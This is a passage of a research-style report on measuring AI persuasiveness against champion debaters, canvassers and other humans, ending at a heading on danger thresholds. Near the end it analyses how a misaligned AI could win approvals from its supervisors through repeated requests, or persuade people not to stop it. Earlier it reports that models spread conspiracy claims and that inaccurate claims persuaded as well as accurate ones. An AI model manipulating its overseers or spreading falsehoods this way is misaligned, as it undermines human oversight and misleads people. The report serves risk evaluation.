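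Outlook India's *How China Is Allegedly Using LinkedIn & Others To Recruit Government Insiders* describes what follows such an offer. Recruiters pick out applicants with useful access, interview them, and pay them up to $1,000 per report. Many applicants think they are working for a real consultancy or think tank. The recruiters press them for non-public information later, once they are used to the money.

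Nearly all the documented uses of AI come at the start of this process. OpenAI banned a small group of accounts, probably Chinese, used to draft emails to American state officials and policy analysts in the name of a consulting firm. Newsbomb's *Κινέζοι κατάσκοποι «ψάρευαν» πληροφορίες από πρώην αξιωματούχους των ΗΠΑ μέσω αγγελιών*, a Greek report on a CNN investigation, says that Chinese operatives used AI and stolen identities to make sham consultancies look real. The FBI seized 13 of their websites but has not yet established the extent of the damage.

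Attracting applicants may never have been the difficult part. Newsbomb describes Dickson Yeo, a Singaporean who set up a sham consultancy in 2018, before modern chatbots. According to the US Department of Justice, 90 percent of the CVs he received came from American military and government personnel with security clearances. If one man could get that response with job advertisements, better-written ones are unlikely to add much. AI would matter more if it could judge which applicants might cooperate and lead them, over months, to break the law.

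None of these experiments compared AI with intelligence recruiters, long-term confidence tricksters, or the specialists who take the money in romance scams. They also left out blackmailers, whose success depends heavily on having something damaging to threaten the victim with, which a test of persuasion wouldn't measure. All these people are hard to recruit for research because they work in secret, and no ethics board would let them use their usual methods on volunteers.

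Clicks are a poor substitute for such tests. A person can click in a second, out of curiosity, without seeing any risk. Someone who betrays a secret usually has time to reconsider, may have to do it repeatedly, and risks prison. Even for ordinary fraud, Heiding and colleagues had to assume that between 0.6 and 7.9 percent of clicks lead to a payment, a thirteenfold range. Two persuaders with the same click rate could therefore steal very different amounts.

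Click rates could overstate or understate an AI's skill at manipulation. An AI that writes excellent first messages may fail when a frightened official starts asking hard questions, or its patience may make it more effective over six months than its click rate suggests. Installing an app after a week of conversation is a somewhat better measure because it requires trust, but the participant still gives up almost nothing. Until researchers can test requests that people have a real reason to refuse, equal click rates for AI and humans are weak evidence that AI can manipulate officials or other decision-makers as well as a trained recruiter can.

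## How to test AI against elite persuaders

Elite persuaders are much easier to study than scammers or spies. Champion debaters have public records, fundraising firms track how many people donate, and both will join an experiment if it pays well enough. Researchers can therefore test AI against the best available humans (a ceiling comparison). Until recently, however, the humans in such tests were rarely very good persuaders.

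If an AI persuades better than the humans in a test, that shows only that it beat those people under those conditions. If they were tired, unprepared or arguing for something they thought was false, those handicaps explain part of the AI's lead. So most of the effort in a good test goes into choosing the human persuaders and setting the conditions they work under.

### Building a strong human group

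Job titles are a poor guide to skill at the task in the experiment. A champion debater gives speeches that judges prefer, but may not be good at changing a stranger's mind in a typed chat. A safer way to find elite persuaders is to have many people try the actual task and keep those who change the most opinions. This takes several rounds, because some people will do well in the first by luck. An evaluator who skips selection is comparing AI with average people, even if the study is presented as a test against elite persuaders.

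Researchers should pay human persuaders bonuses based on how far they move opinions, and the bonuses should be large enough to interest a professional. A model performs as well in its thousandth conversation as in its first, but a person on a flat fee has little reason to keep trying as hard.

The AI also has a knowledge advantage because it was trained on a large amount of text about almost any policy, while a human persuader who first sees the topic when the chat opens has to argue from memory. Giving human persuaders several days' notice, paid research time, or a choice of topics they already know reduces this advantage.

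The choice of topic also affects whether persuaders believe what they are arguing, and an experiment with political consultants suggests that this can matter a great deal. For *Comparing the persuasiveness of role-playing large language models and human experts*, Hackenburg, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) collected 18 short messages from eight consultants at American firms. GPT-4 wrote messages for the same positions, and 4,955 Americans each read messages from the consultants, from GPT-4, or from neither. All eight consultants were Democrats, but they had to argue both sides of every issue.

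| Issue | GPT-4's lead when arguing the left-leaning side | GPT-4's lead when arguing the right-leaning side |
|---|---|---|
| Whether US elections are rigged | 0.9 points | 4.1 points |
| Deporting illegal immigrants | −0.1 points | 3.4 points |
| Vaccine mandates | 1.5 points | 6.3 points |

When the consultants argued for their own side, none of the differences between them and GPT-4 was statistically significant. GPT-4 did better every time on the other side, although the result on deportations was not significant after correcting for multiple comparisons. The right-leaning messages were about as long as the others, so the consultants don't seem to have put less effort into them. They may have been worse at making a case they disagreed with. GPT-4 beat the consultants on average in this experiment, but much of its lead came from the messages in which they had to argue against their own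 side.

The researchers also point out that consultants may not often write messages of 8 to 12 sentences. They may be more used to slogans and speeches, which they can develop in teams over weeks or months.

Researchers can easily forget to give human persuaders feedback. People get better at persuasion by finding out what worked, and someone who never sees the ratings may keep repeating an argument that doesn't persuade readers. AI persuaders often benefit from this kind of feedback, because researchers can try several sets of instructions on thousands of people and keep the best one.

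Finally, typing favours the AI. Many elite persuaders make their living by speaking, and when they type they are slower and can't use their voice or presence. Text is still a reasonable medium if the worry is about chatbots, but the test then measures how well experts persuade by typing, and they might do better in person.

### Earlier comparisons

IBM made an early attempt at this sort of test, before modern chatbots, with Project Debater, a system built for live debate. In Scientific American's *AI Can Now Debate with Humans and Sometimes Convince Them, Too*, IBM's Noam Slonim described results from 2021 on 80 topics, judged by a human audience. The system did decently but was "still somewhat inferior on average" to expert human debaters.

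Tests of the first capable chatbots mostly used opponents weaker than elite persuaders. *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025) reports an experiment in which 900 people briefly debated either GPT-4 or another person. Some of the persuaders received basic facts about their opponent, such as demographic details. When GPT-4 had these facts, it was the more persuasive side in 64.4 percent of the debates that did not end in a tie.

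GPT-4's lead was much less certain when it had no personal details about the people it debated. An earlier version of the same work, *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (2024), reports that without those details GPT-4 raised the odds of greater agreement by 21 percent compared with a human opponent, a difference that chance could easily explain (p = 0.31). The human opponents were ordinary participants, so even a clear win would only have shown that GPT-4 was more persuasive than a random person.

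By mid-2025, the published results were mixed. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined 12 comparisons from seven studies with 17,422 participants. On average, AI was more persuasive than humans by 0.02 standard deviations, with an interval from −0.05 to 0.09. The average difference would be half a point on a 100-point scale where ratings have a standard deviation of 25.

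This average is not a good guide to AI's performance against experts. The search for studies ended in May 2025, seven of the 12 comparisons used a single written message instead of a conversation, and the newest model was Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The human side combined covert propaganda, campaign advertisements, people who debated for a survey fee and people who earned bonuses for influencing people's quiz answers, so the average doesn't describe AI's lead over any group that an evaluator might choose.

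Hölbling and colleagues tried to explain why results varied so much between studies. When they considered several factors together in one model, AI did better in conversations than in single messages, by about half a standard deviation. But they estimated six quantities from 12 results, and they warn that the model may fit their data too closely.

The quiz study was the most interesting of the seven for test design, because the human persuaders had a financial reason to try. The 50 most persuasive each won £10. Quiz takers answered ten questions while either a person or Claude 3.5 Sonnet argued for a right or wrong answer. They went along with Claude 67.5 percent of the time and with the human persuaders 59.9 percent of the time.

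The gap was widest when the persuader argued for a wrong answer, at 45.7 percent for Claude and 35.4 percent for humans. Claude's lead shrank during the quiz, from about 13 points on the first question to about 4 on the tenth, apparently because people trusted it less after noticing that it had defended a wrong answer. The human persuaders were more motivated than most, but they were unselected members of the public, and £10 is too little to attract many professionals.

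*This House Debates AI* (2026) describes a test with better opponents, in which a language model faced human experts in formal debates. Five raters judged each anonymised debate. The model won 51.2 percent of the time and came sixth out of 21 debaters. It scored higher than the humans on clarity, confidence and formality, but about the same on evidence, originality and how convincing it was.

However, the raters were choosing a winner, and people can admire a case without accepting it. The raters' own views did tend to move towards the side they picked, but an evaluator who cares about opinion change should still measure it directly.

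### Five human groups against AI

The 2026 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues with canvassers and champion debaters deal with most of the problems above. They cover 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people between October 2025 and May 2026. The researchers registered their main plans before collecting data, which makes it harder to pick a flattering analysis afterwards. Participants did not know whether their partner was a person or an AI.

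The expert persuaders chose which issues to argue, researched them in advance, practised on real participants and could win bonuses of £1,000. The canvassers received the issues a week ahead, earned £140 an hour and competed for the same prizes as the tournament winners. The AI models came from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, and had instructions to rely on information, the strategy that had worked best in earlier experiments.

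| Human group | Number of persuaders | Selection and practice | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 | None | 8.2 points |
| Tournament winners | 87 | Four selection rounds, which also served as practice | 5.6 points |
| Elite debaters | 56 | World championship debaters, with about five practice conversations | 4.6 points |
| Coached elite debaters | 43 | The same, plus coaching against the AI | 4.1 points |
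| Professional canvassers | 19 | A median of about 10,000 conversations in their careers | 5.9 points |

The tournament winners did nearly as well as the elite debaters. The AI's lead over tournament winners was 2.6 points smaller than its lead over random people, and its lead over elite debaters was only one point smaller still. Winners of a public tournament therefore seem to be a good substitute when an evaluator can't recruit elite debaters. The AI's lead over the tournament winners was also slightly smaller than its lead over the canvassers, although the canvassers faced some different models in a later experiment.

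The coaching tool let debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them, review their results and see what the AI would have said at important moments. Coaching may have removed nearly a third of the AI's lead. The coached debaters were 4.1 points behind, while the uncoached debaters were 6.0 points behind when compared only with the AI in their own experiment. The table shows a smaller drop, from 4.6 points to 4.1, because the 4.6 comes from pooling AI conversations across experiments. The coached debaters also had more experience of the task by then, and some of the improvement could have come from that.

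Individual persuaders within each group differed surprisingly little, and none did better than the AI. Across the groups, the researchers estimate a standard deviation of about 0.7 points in persuaders' true effects. If that estimate is right, a debater better than about 98 percent of the group moves opinion only 1.4 points more than the average debater.

For the uncoached debaters, the estimated spread was zero, and the researchers substituted the 0.7 to be cautious. The zero means that the differences among the 56 debaters looked no bigger than luck would produce. They may still have differed in skill, because they averaged only about 18 conversations each, which is too few to tell a brilliant persuader from a lucky one.

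The small spread also suggests that talent was not the only reason the tournament winners did well. With a standard deviation of 0.7, even perfectly picking the best 87 people out of 1,154 would raise the average by only about 1.3 points, half of the 2.6 that the winners gained. Practice, preparation and prizes may explain the rest, or ordinary people may vary more than the pooled figure implies. Either way, an evaluator should probably budget for preparation as well as for finding exceptional people.

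### Donations and lasting effects

People can change a policy rating without giving anything up, so Hackenburg and colleagues also tested whether the AI could get people to give away money. They worked with AppcoUK, a firm that had raised funds for Save the Children for seven years. Participants talked to one of its canvassers or to Claude Opus 4.6, or had an unrelated conversation. They could then give the charity any part of a £1 bonus.

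| | Extra donation compared with the control group | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 21.3p | 16.6p to 26.0p |
| Professional canvassers | 6.6p | 1.5p to 11.6p |
| AI's lead | 14.7p | 11.3p to 18.1p |

The AI was about three times as effective, though the wide interval for the canvassers' effect makes that ratio rather uncertain. It increased the share of people who gave anything by 6 percentage points more than the canvassers did, and its donors also gave more.

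This result matters because facts don't always change behaviour as well as they change opinions. Earlier experiments by some of the same researchers had found that information-heavy conversations were less effective at getting people to take political action. For the donation test, they therefore told the AI to focus on what a gift would achieve, such as how one person's donation leads to a measurable outcome. This gave the AI the advantage of starting with a strategy that others had already tested.

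The canvassers' experience was in asking for much larger donations. AppcoUK's campaigns for the charity raised £824,297 from 22,583 donors, or about £36.50 each, whereas this test involved asking people for part of a £1 bonus they had just received. A canvasser's skill may lie mostly in overcoming people's reluctance to give larger amounts, in which case the test gave them little chance to use it.

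The effect on donations also faded. About four and a half months later, the researchers gave participants another £1 and could no longer detect an effect of either the AI or the canvassers. A little of the AI's effect on opinions was still detectable in the follow-up after 5 to 10 months, which 2,782 people answered, but the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero.

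The AI's lasting effect is small, but it counts against one explanation of the original result, that participants only said what the researchers seemed to want to hear. The researchers did not preregister the follow-up, and only some participants came back, though the AI and human groups returned at similar rates.

### Slowing the AI to human speed

The AI's messages averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took 95 seconds to send 54 words. To find out how much length and speed mattered, Hackenburg and colleagues added a restricted AI to the experiment with the coached debaters. Its targets were 51 words per message and a 92-second delay.

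The delay was easy to program, but the length was not, because models follow instructions about word counts only loosely. The researchers corrected for this by changing the requested length each day:

new target = (debaters' average − share collected × AI's average so far) ÷ (1 − share collected)

Suppose half the conversations are complete and the AI has averaged 60 words instead of 51. The new target is (51 − 0.5 × 60) ÷ 0.5, or 42 words. If the AI keeps to 42, its average over the whole experiment will be 51. In practice, the AI averaged 55 words, very close to the debaters' average.

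| Persuader | Words per message | Seconds before sending | Effect compared with the unrestricted AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elite debaters | 54 | 95 | −6.0 points |
| Coached elite debaters | 59 | 110 | −4.1 points |
| Restricted AI | 55 | 92 | −4.2 points |
| Unrestricted AI | 294 | Under 1 | 0 |

The restricted AI was almost exactly as persuasive as the coached debaters. Software randomly assigned participants to the two versions of the AI, so this is good evidence that the AI's lead over the coached debaters came from writing more, or faster. The experiment can't show which mattered, because the restriction changed both. The uncoached debaters did slightly worse than the restricted AI, but they took part in a different experiment, so that comparison is less reliable.

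The researchers think that writing more is persuasive because it lets the persuader make more claims. They used software to pick out every checkable statement and then looked for evidence on the web. The unrestricted AI made about 37 claims per conversation and the restricted one about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89 percent of the variation in persuasive effect. After they adjusted for the number of claims, the difference between humans and AI was about one point and not statistically significant.

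The relationship is logarithmic, so each doubling of the number of claims is associated with roughly the same gain. An increase from 12 claims to 37, a little over one and a half doublings, was associated with a gain of 4.2 points, or about 2.6 points per doubling. If the claims themselves cause the persuasion, a debater who makes 12 claims would need about 12 more to gain 2.6 points and then another 24 to gain the same again, which is hard to do by typing.

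Participants' ratings fit this account. They rated the restricted AI about 12 points lower than the unrestricted one on the strength of its arguments and on how much they had learned, but only 6 or 7 points lower on how well it understood them and how enjoyable it was. It also seemed more human. Style seems a less likely explanation, because the AI in the 2026 experiments used fewer emphatic words, such as "absolutely" and "completely", than the people did. The quiz experiment had linked part of Claude's advantage to such words.

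In 71 percent of the human conversations, the persuader reported relying mainly on stories, shared values or careful listening. These conversations were about as persuasive as the ones based on information, so the humans don't seem to have lost because they told stories or asked questions instead of listing facts.

The evidence about the number of claims is still weaker than the evidence about speed and length, because the researchers assigned the restriction at random but not the number of claims. Persuaders who make more claims may also differ in other ways. Even if the number does matter, it isn't clear why. Each claim may add a little, making more claims may raise the chance of including one that suits a particular reader, or people may take many claims as a sign of a strong case.

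### Inaccurate claims

Inaccurate claims had about the same association with persuasion as accurate ones, and the total number of claims predicted the effect better than the number of accurate ones did. Participants also seemed mostly unable to notice inaccuracy, since the share of a persuader's claims that were wrong had almost no correlation (0.05) with the feeling that the partner had lied or made things up.

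A persuader who makes things up can produce claims faster than one who checks them, so a test that scores only changes of opinion may make a careful expert look less persuasive than a careless one. Some of the AI models were more accurate on average than the human groups and others were far less accurate, so the AI's lead does not simply come from dishonesty.

Evaluators should report accuracy alongside persuasive effect, for both people and models. Repeating the comparison with only claims that pass a fact-check would also help show how much of a model's lead an honest user could keep. Someone running a covert campaign would presumably be willing to use false claims too.

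The quiz experiment suggests that people do notice in some settings, since they trusted Claude less after recognising that it was defending a wrong answer. But the questions were often ones they could already answer, such as whether Canberra is the capital of Australia. Few people can check a claim about housing policy from memory during a chat.

### Whether slowing the AI makes the test fairer

The restricted test is fairer if the question is whether AI is better than people at choosing what to say. With the same word count and time, AI was about as persuasive as a coached champion. That is impressive, but it doesn't suggest that AI has a persuasive ability humans lack.

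For most judgments about risk, though, the AI should be tested at its normal speed. Speed is one of its real abilities, and a campaign has no reason to make it wait 92 seconds before each reply. If an evaluator reported only the tie, readers might conclude that AI adds nothing to what a debater can do, even though the faster AI that a campaign would use was 4.1 points ahead.

In some cases the restricted version is the realistic one. A fraudster posing as a lonely engineer can't send 300 polished words in under a second without arousing suspicion. Text-message campaigns face a similar limit, because few people want to read a long message from a number they don't know. For these uses, the unrestricted result probably overstates how persuasive each conversation would be.

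Testers could also make the comparison fairer by letting the human persuaders work faster. The chat software blocked pasted text and did not let them type while they waited for a reply. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that these rules may have slowed people down compared with settings where they could paste in prepared answers. This matters because the AI's lead seems to come from how much it says.

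A future test could let debaters paste in passages they had written themselves, under supervision, before the chat. It could also have three debaters share one account, one to read, one to look up facts and one to type. If such a team matched the unrestricted AI, we would know that well-funded organisations could already buy this level of persuasion, at a high price per conversation. If the team still lost, the case that AI offers something new would be stronger.

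### What the tests leave out

All the persuaders were strangers to the people they talked to. A lot of real persuasion happens between people who know each other, and a doctor or an old friend may persuade someone with one sentence when a stranger making 37 claims can't. Beating strangers is still relevant to canvassing or cold fundraising, where human persuaders are strangers too, but it is much weaker evidence that an AI could outdo a trusted colleague.

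Speech might also change the result. At an ordinary pace of about 150 words a minute, a debater could say nearly 240 words in the 95 seconds it took to type 54, which would close most of the gap in volume. An AI can talk too, but it would have to keep to a speed listeners can follow, instead of producing 294 words in a second. If its lead comes from volume, that lead could shrink a good deal in spoken debate. On the other hand, Hackenburg and colleagues note that studies of video messages have found only small gains over text, so a voice and a face may add less than professionals believe.

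The AI's advantage held in participants' first sessions and in 45 of 49 subgroups, so it doesn't depend on one unusual kind of person. But all the participants were paid volunteers who had agreed to hold a conversation, and the researchers removed people who failed a test of engagement. Evidence of comparable effects outside experiments remains weak.

Experienced salespeople, negotiators and politicians did not take part, and some of them might do better than debaters, who train mainly to win over judges. The AI models tested date from May 2026 or earlier, and developers have released stronger ones since, so the best systems now available may have larger leads than the table shows.

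The stakes never exceeded a rating or a £1 bonus. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest measuring effects on votes, large or repeated donations, and compliance with public health policy. These tests would be slower and more expensive, and some would raise ethical problems, but they might favour a different kind of persuader. Someone deciding whether to give £500 will probably want to know who they are dealing with, and a good fundraiser may be better at answering that question than at typing facts.

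## Whether the best human persuaders mark an upper limit

In a post from October 2023, which Tadepalli quotes, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman wrote that he expected AI to be "capable of superhuman persuasion well before it is superhuman at general intelligence". He thought this might lead to "some very strange outcomes". AI has since beaten champion debaters in typed conversation, so in a narrow sense the prediction has come true. The worry behind it is a ceiling argument, which runs roughly as follows:

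1. The most persuasive people in history show how much harm persuasion can do.
2. AI is now more persuasive than the best people.
3. So history no longer tells us how much harm persuasion can do.
4. So harms that no human persuader has ever achieved are now possible.

The argument is a response to the common reassurance that people have always tried to manipulate one another and society has coped. It doesn't show that such harms are likely.

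### Whether history ever set a limit

The great persuaders of the past show the limits of persuasion only if they were limited by skill, and often they were limited by time. At 14 minutes per conversation, a champion debater could talk to about 34 people in an eight-hour day, and would need more than a century of working days to talk to a million. An AI no better than the debater could hold all those conversations at once, if it could find a million willing people. AI could therefore have effects beyond those seen in the past without being more persuasive than the best humans.

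Past persuaders also had rivals. If both parties in an election use the same AI, their efforts may partly cancel out. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that power could then pass to the company that makes the AI, because it can decide which positions its models will argue for. It is hard to think of a human persuader who has had such control over both sides of an argument.

### How far ahead AI is

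In the 2026 experiments, the AI beat elite debaters by 4.6 points on a 100-point scale. Human persuaders differed so little from one another (an estimated standard deviation of 0.7 points) that this puts the AI more than six standard deviations above the average debater, far outside the human range, although the lead is small in absolute terms.

Among participants who began by opposing the policy, 48 percent supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24 to 34 percent for the human groups. That is a big difference, but the AI still failed to persuade about half of these participants, who had nothing to lose by changing their minds. OpenAI once set its highest danger level for persuasion at convincing "almost anyone" to act against their own interests, which is much harder.

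Tadepalli calls the experiments "easy-mode persuasion" and, in response to predictions like Altman's, says that nothing comparable has shown up in elections or on social media. This is good evidence that AI can't yet convince nearly everyone, since an AI that could would not need ideal conditions and would be hard to miss. But Tadepalli deliberately leaves out other routes to influence, such as an AI controlling what a platform recommends.

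### Whether elite persuaders are a distinct class

Research on campaign professionals suggests that the best human persuaders are not close to the limit of what is possible, which would make beating them less significant.

Broockman, Kalla and colleagues (2024), in *Political practitioners poorly predict which messages persuade the public*, tested whether professionals can tell a strong message from a weak one. According to Yale University's *Political pros no better than public in predicting which messages persuade* (2024), the researchers collected 172 real campaign messages on 21 issues, such as legalising marijuana, and measured their effects in a survey experiment with 23,167 people. They then asked 1,524 political practitioners and 21,247 members of the public to predict the results.

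The practitioners and the public both did barely better than chance. The public expected larger effects than the practitioners did, but once the researchers adjusted for this, the practitioners' predictions were not meaningfully better. Neither experience nor expertise on an issue improved their predictions, although 91 percent of the practitioners said they were directly involved in developing messages.

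Some evidence points the other way. In *Politicizing mask-wearing*, academics and behavioural science practitioners predicted the effects of seven messages about face masks better than laypeople did, though every group overestimated the effects.

Poor judgement matters because some messages persuade more than others. *How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* (Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues, 2024) analysed 617 advertisements that 51 American campaigns had tested on more than 500,000 people. In the 2018 races, the average advertisement moved vote choice by 2.3 points, with a standard deviation of 1.5 between advertisements. In the 2020 presidential race, the figures were 0.8 and 0.3. Popular theories, such as the idea that negative or emotional advertisements work better, explained very little of this variation. Some features that predicted success in 2018 failed to do so in 2020.

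These figures give a rough idea of how much a persuader could improve on professional judgement. If the effects follow a bell curve, the best of 100 advertisements would have moved vote choice by about 6 points in 2018 and 1.6 points in the 2020 presidential race. A persuader who could always find the best message would therefore do about two to two and a half times as well as one who chose at random. That is a large gain, but far short of being able to convince almost anyone.

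Picking a message is also a different skill from holding a conversation, in which a good persuader can adjust to the listener. Hackenburg and colleagues cite field experiments in which professional canvassers durably changed political attitudes through long conversations. In their own text experiments, the human persuaders' effect had almost disappeared after 5 to 10 months. The issues and settings differed, but the contrast suggests that people may be more persuasive than they appear in typed chats with strangers.

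Deep canvassing, a style built on long and sympathetic conversation, doesn't seem to transfer easily from human canvassers to chatbots. In 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, AI models told to use it were less persuasive than models simply told to be as persuasive as possible.

### What makes AI more persuasive

The 2025 experiments published in *Science* are the best guide to how much more persuasive AI could become. The researchers varied the models' size, training and instructions across 707 political issues.

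| Change | Gain in persuasive effect |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing power in the initial training | 1.6 points |
| A newer GPT-4o of about the same size, with different later training | 3.5 points |
| Software that picks the most persuasive of several draft replies | 2.3 points for open models, 0.6 for commercial ones |
| Extra training on successful conversations | 0.3 points, not statistically significant |
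| Instructions to use facts and evidence | 2.3 points |
| Personal information about the listener | 0.4 points |

The software that picks replies automates the testing that campaigns do. The researchers trained a model on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind. The chatbot then drafted at least 12 replies at every turn and sent the one predicted to persuade most. This raised the effect of a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, from about 6 points to about 9, making it at least as persuasive as the GPT-4o of August 2024. Many small models can run on a laptop, so safeguards on the largest commercial models would not stop a determined propagandist from building a persuasive chatbot.

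The small gain from personal information is evidence against one reason for expecting AI to persuade far better than the best humans. A salesman, a preacher and a politician may each win over different listeners, so an AI that could imitate whichever one suited each listener would beat all three. But knowing people's initial views, and in some versions their age, gender and politics, never added more than 1 point. This doesn't fully test the idea, because a persuader might learn much more about someone over months than from a short questionnaire.

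The researchers estimated that an AI combining the most persuasive options would move opinion by 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 in the average condition. Among people who initially disagreed, the estimate was 26.5 points. Nearly 30 percent of this AI's claims would be inaccurate, compared with 16 percent on average. The inaccuracy may be a side effect rather than the cause of the extra persuasion. When the researchers told one model to use fabricated information, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive.

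The 15.9-point effect is for the best methods of early 2025 and is not a permanent limit. The newer models in the 2026 experiments made about 37 claims per conversation, compared with 22 for the estimated best combination, but moved opinion less, by about 13 or 14 points. The comparison is rough because the issues differed, but it doesn't suggest that persuasive effects are growing quickly.

An earlier study found diminishing returns from making models larger. For *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2024) had 24 models write 720 short messages and tested the messages on 25,982 Americans. Each doubling of a model's size was associated with a gain of about 0.9 points, so going from 150 to 300 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) added only as much as going from 5 to 10 billion.

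The larger models seemed to do better mainly because they wrote coherently and stuck to the assigned topic and side. The largest already did this perfectly, so the researchers expected little further gain from size and put the ceiling for a single message at about 12 points. According to Bocconi University, the researchers' best-fitting curve implies that a model ten times larger would gain less than 1 point, although the doubling rule alone would give nearly 3. The researchers had not trained any of the models to persuade, and said the ceiling could be higher for models trained to do so.

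It isn't yet clear which kind of training works best. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues, 2026) tested versions of a small Llama model on 835 people. Training the model to imitate persuasive arguments raised its effect by 0.3 standard deviations over a version trained only on conspiracy texts. Then training it to prefer the stronger of two arguments added nothing. In the 2025 experiments, imitation training made no significant difference, but picking the most promising reply helped.

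All these results are about opinions, and the limit for behaviour may be quite different. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, the approaches that changed attitudes most were not the ones that changed behaviour most. The amount people said they had learned correlated strongly with the change in their attitudes (0.85), but not with the change in their behaviour (−0.16).

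### Persuading people of falsehoods

Truth would set a limit on harmful persuasion if people could tell good evidence from invented evidence. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 3,996 Americans. Each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and a chatbot then argued for or against it. A version of GPT-4o without safeguards raised belief by 13.6 points when it argued for the theory and lowered it by 12.1 when it argued against. The 1.5-point difference could be due to chance. The ordinary GPT-4o did about as well in both directions.

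Some newer models were more effective. Claude Opus 4.6 raised belief by 23.2 points and xAI's Grok 4 by 20.9. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 usually ignored the instruction and argued against the theory, so belief fell by 14 points.

Arguing for something false therefore did not reduce the average effect, but it may have made the largest shifts rarer. The version of GPT-4o without safeguards moved 7 percent of people at least 40 points towards the conspiracy theory when it argued for it, and 16 percent at least that far away when it argued against it. The new beliefs were also easy to reverse. A second conversation that corrected the false claims cut belief by 19.2 points, to below where it had started. But this conversation came straight after the first, so the result doesn't show whether beliefs become harder to reverse over time.

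People were also reluctant to pass the theories on. After Claude had argued for a theory, the share willing to post in its favour rose by 8.8 percentage points, which was not quite statistically significant. The rise was about the same with Grok 4 and smaller with Gemini 3 Pro. With GPT-5.2, which mostly argued against the theories anyway, the share fell by 20.8 points. When the researchers told the models to argue against a theory, the share fell by 23.9 points on average.

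When the researchers told GPT-4o to use only accurate information, its effect in favour of the theories fell to 4.6 points. It could still mislead people by choosing true facts selectively.

Every participant started out unsure, and no human persuaders took part, so the results don't show that AI could convert a firm sceptic or that it would do better than a skilled human conspiracy theorist.

### Repeated conversations

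A preacher or a friend can work on someone for years, and so could a chatbot that people use every day. Most experiments measure a single conversation. If every conversation adds the same amount and the total fades at a steady rate in between, the total approaches a limit:

limit = effect of one conversation ÷ (1 − share that remains until the next)

Suppose that each conversation adds 10 points and 40 percent of the effect remains a month later, roughly as in the 2025 experiments. With one conversation a month, the total effect would level off at about 17 points. With one a week, about 80 percent of the effect would remain by the next conversation, and the total would level off at about 50 points, enough to move someone from neutral to complete agreement.

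The weekly figure is hard to believe, because the AI would probably run out of new arguments and the person might tire of the subject. But the example shows how much depends on whether effects accumulate, which Hackenburg and colleagues list as an open question.

Evidence on this is only beginning to appear. *Talk2AI* (2026) is a dataset of conversations in which 770 Italians each discussed one topic, such as climate change, with the same AI model over four weeks. Researchers can use it to study how opinions change over repeated conversations. In *Tailored to you* (2026), people felt closer to a chatbot and told it more about themselves over successive sessions. The study can't show whether one caused the other, but both could help a persuader.

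Some effects may also last longer than those on policy opinions. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), a chatbot argued for stricter moral standards. Participants then rated certain acts as more immoral, with the average rising from 3.2 to 4.4 on a scale with a midpoint of 5. Two weeks later, the average was 4.7. Only 26 people took part in this test, so it needs repeating with a larger group.

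### Persuaders no experiment has tested

Negotiators, politicians, religious leaders and trusted friends may all be more persuasive than a champion debater, but much of their power comes from their position. A negotiator can offer a concession, a politician can promise a policy, a religious leader has authority and a congregation, and a friend has years of trust. A politician or religious leader who had to type anonymously would lose these advantages and might do no better than the debaters did.

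Politicians are especially hard to compare with a chatbot. *Exploring the direct and indirect effects of elite influence on public opinion* notes that many people pay little attention to politicians' messages and probably come across them second-hand, through friends or social media. A test that measures one conversation would miss this indirect exposure.

For these groups, an evaluator should ask both whether an AI argues better and whether it could gain a similar position. A friend's position may be the easiest to gain, since people already grow closer to chatbots as they use them. *Slightly super persuasion will do* describes a hypothetical AI, likeable but not necessarily clever, that attracts several talented people who then work on its behalf, for instance by winning over a politician. Such an AI might never need to win an argument with a champion debater.

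### Which harms need more than human ability

Most of the harms people fear from AI persuasion don't require an AI more persuasive than the best humans. Propagandists can benefit from cheap, mediocre posts, and fraudsters can benefit from an AI that fails nine times in ten. A campaign in a very close election may need to move only a few voters.

*Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* makes a similar point about more dramatic dangers. An AI might persuade an official of something only slightly outlandish, such as a false story that a longtime adviser is secretly undermining them. It would not have to convince anyone of an obvious falsehood like 1 + 1 = 3. Human schemers have told lies like the one about the adviser for centuries, so a more persuasive AI would mainly make such lies succeed more often.

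An AI that could convince almost anyone to act against their own interests would need abilities far beyond any known human's. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, thezvi argues that society might be unable to stop such an AI once it was in use, because it would persuade people not to stop it. That is a reason to watch for this level of ability well before any model reaches it, even though current results fall far short.

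An AI trying to influence its own supervisors falls somewhere in between. People sometimes talk their colleagues into unwise approvals, so ordinary persuasive ability may be enough if a single person decides and the AI can keep asking. If each request had an independent 1 percent chance of success, 100 requests would have a 63 percent chance of producing at least one approval. Supervisors can lower that chance by recording refusals and treating repeated requests as a warning sign.

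Exceptional persuasive ability makes more difference when several people must agree. Suppose three supervisors decide separately. An AI that can persuade each of them 10 percent of the time would get all three approvals once in 1,000 attempts, while one that can persuade each of them half the time would get all three once in eight. The second AI is five times as likely to persuade any one supervisor, but 125 times as likely to persuade all three.

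## Danger thresholds defined by a type of human persuader

OpenAI (2023) included comparisons with humans in the first version of its Preparedness Framework, its policy for testing models for catastrophic risks. The policy rated persuasion risk as Low, Medium, High or Critical. OpenAI could release a model only if it scored Medium or below with its safety measures in place, and could develop it further only if it scored High or below.

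The boundary between Medium and High determined whether the public could use a model, but OpenAI defined High by a kind of persuader that its tests did not include.

### The four levels

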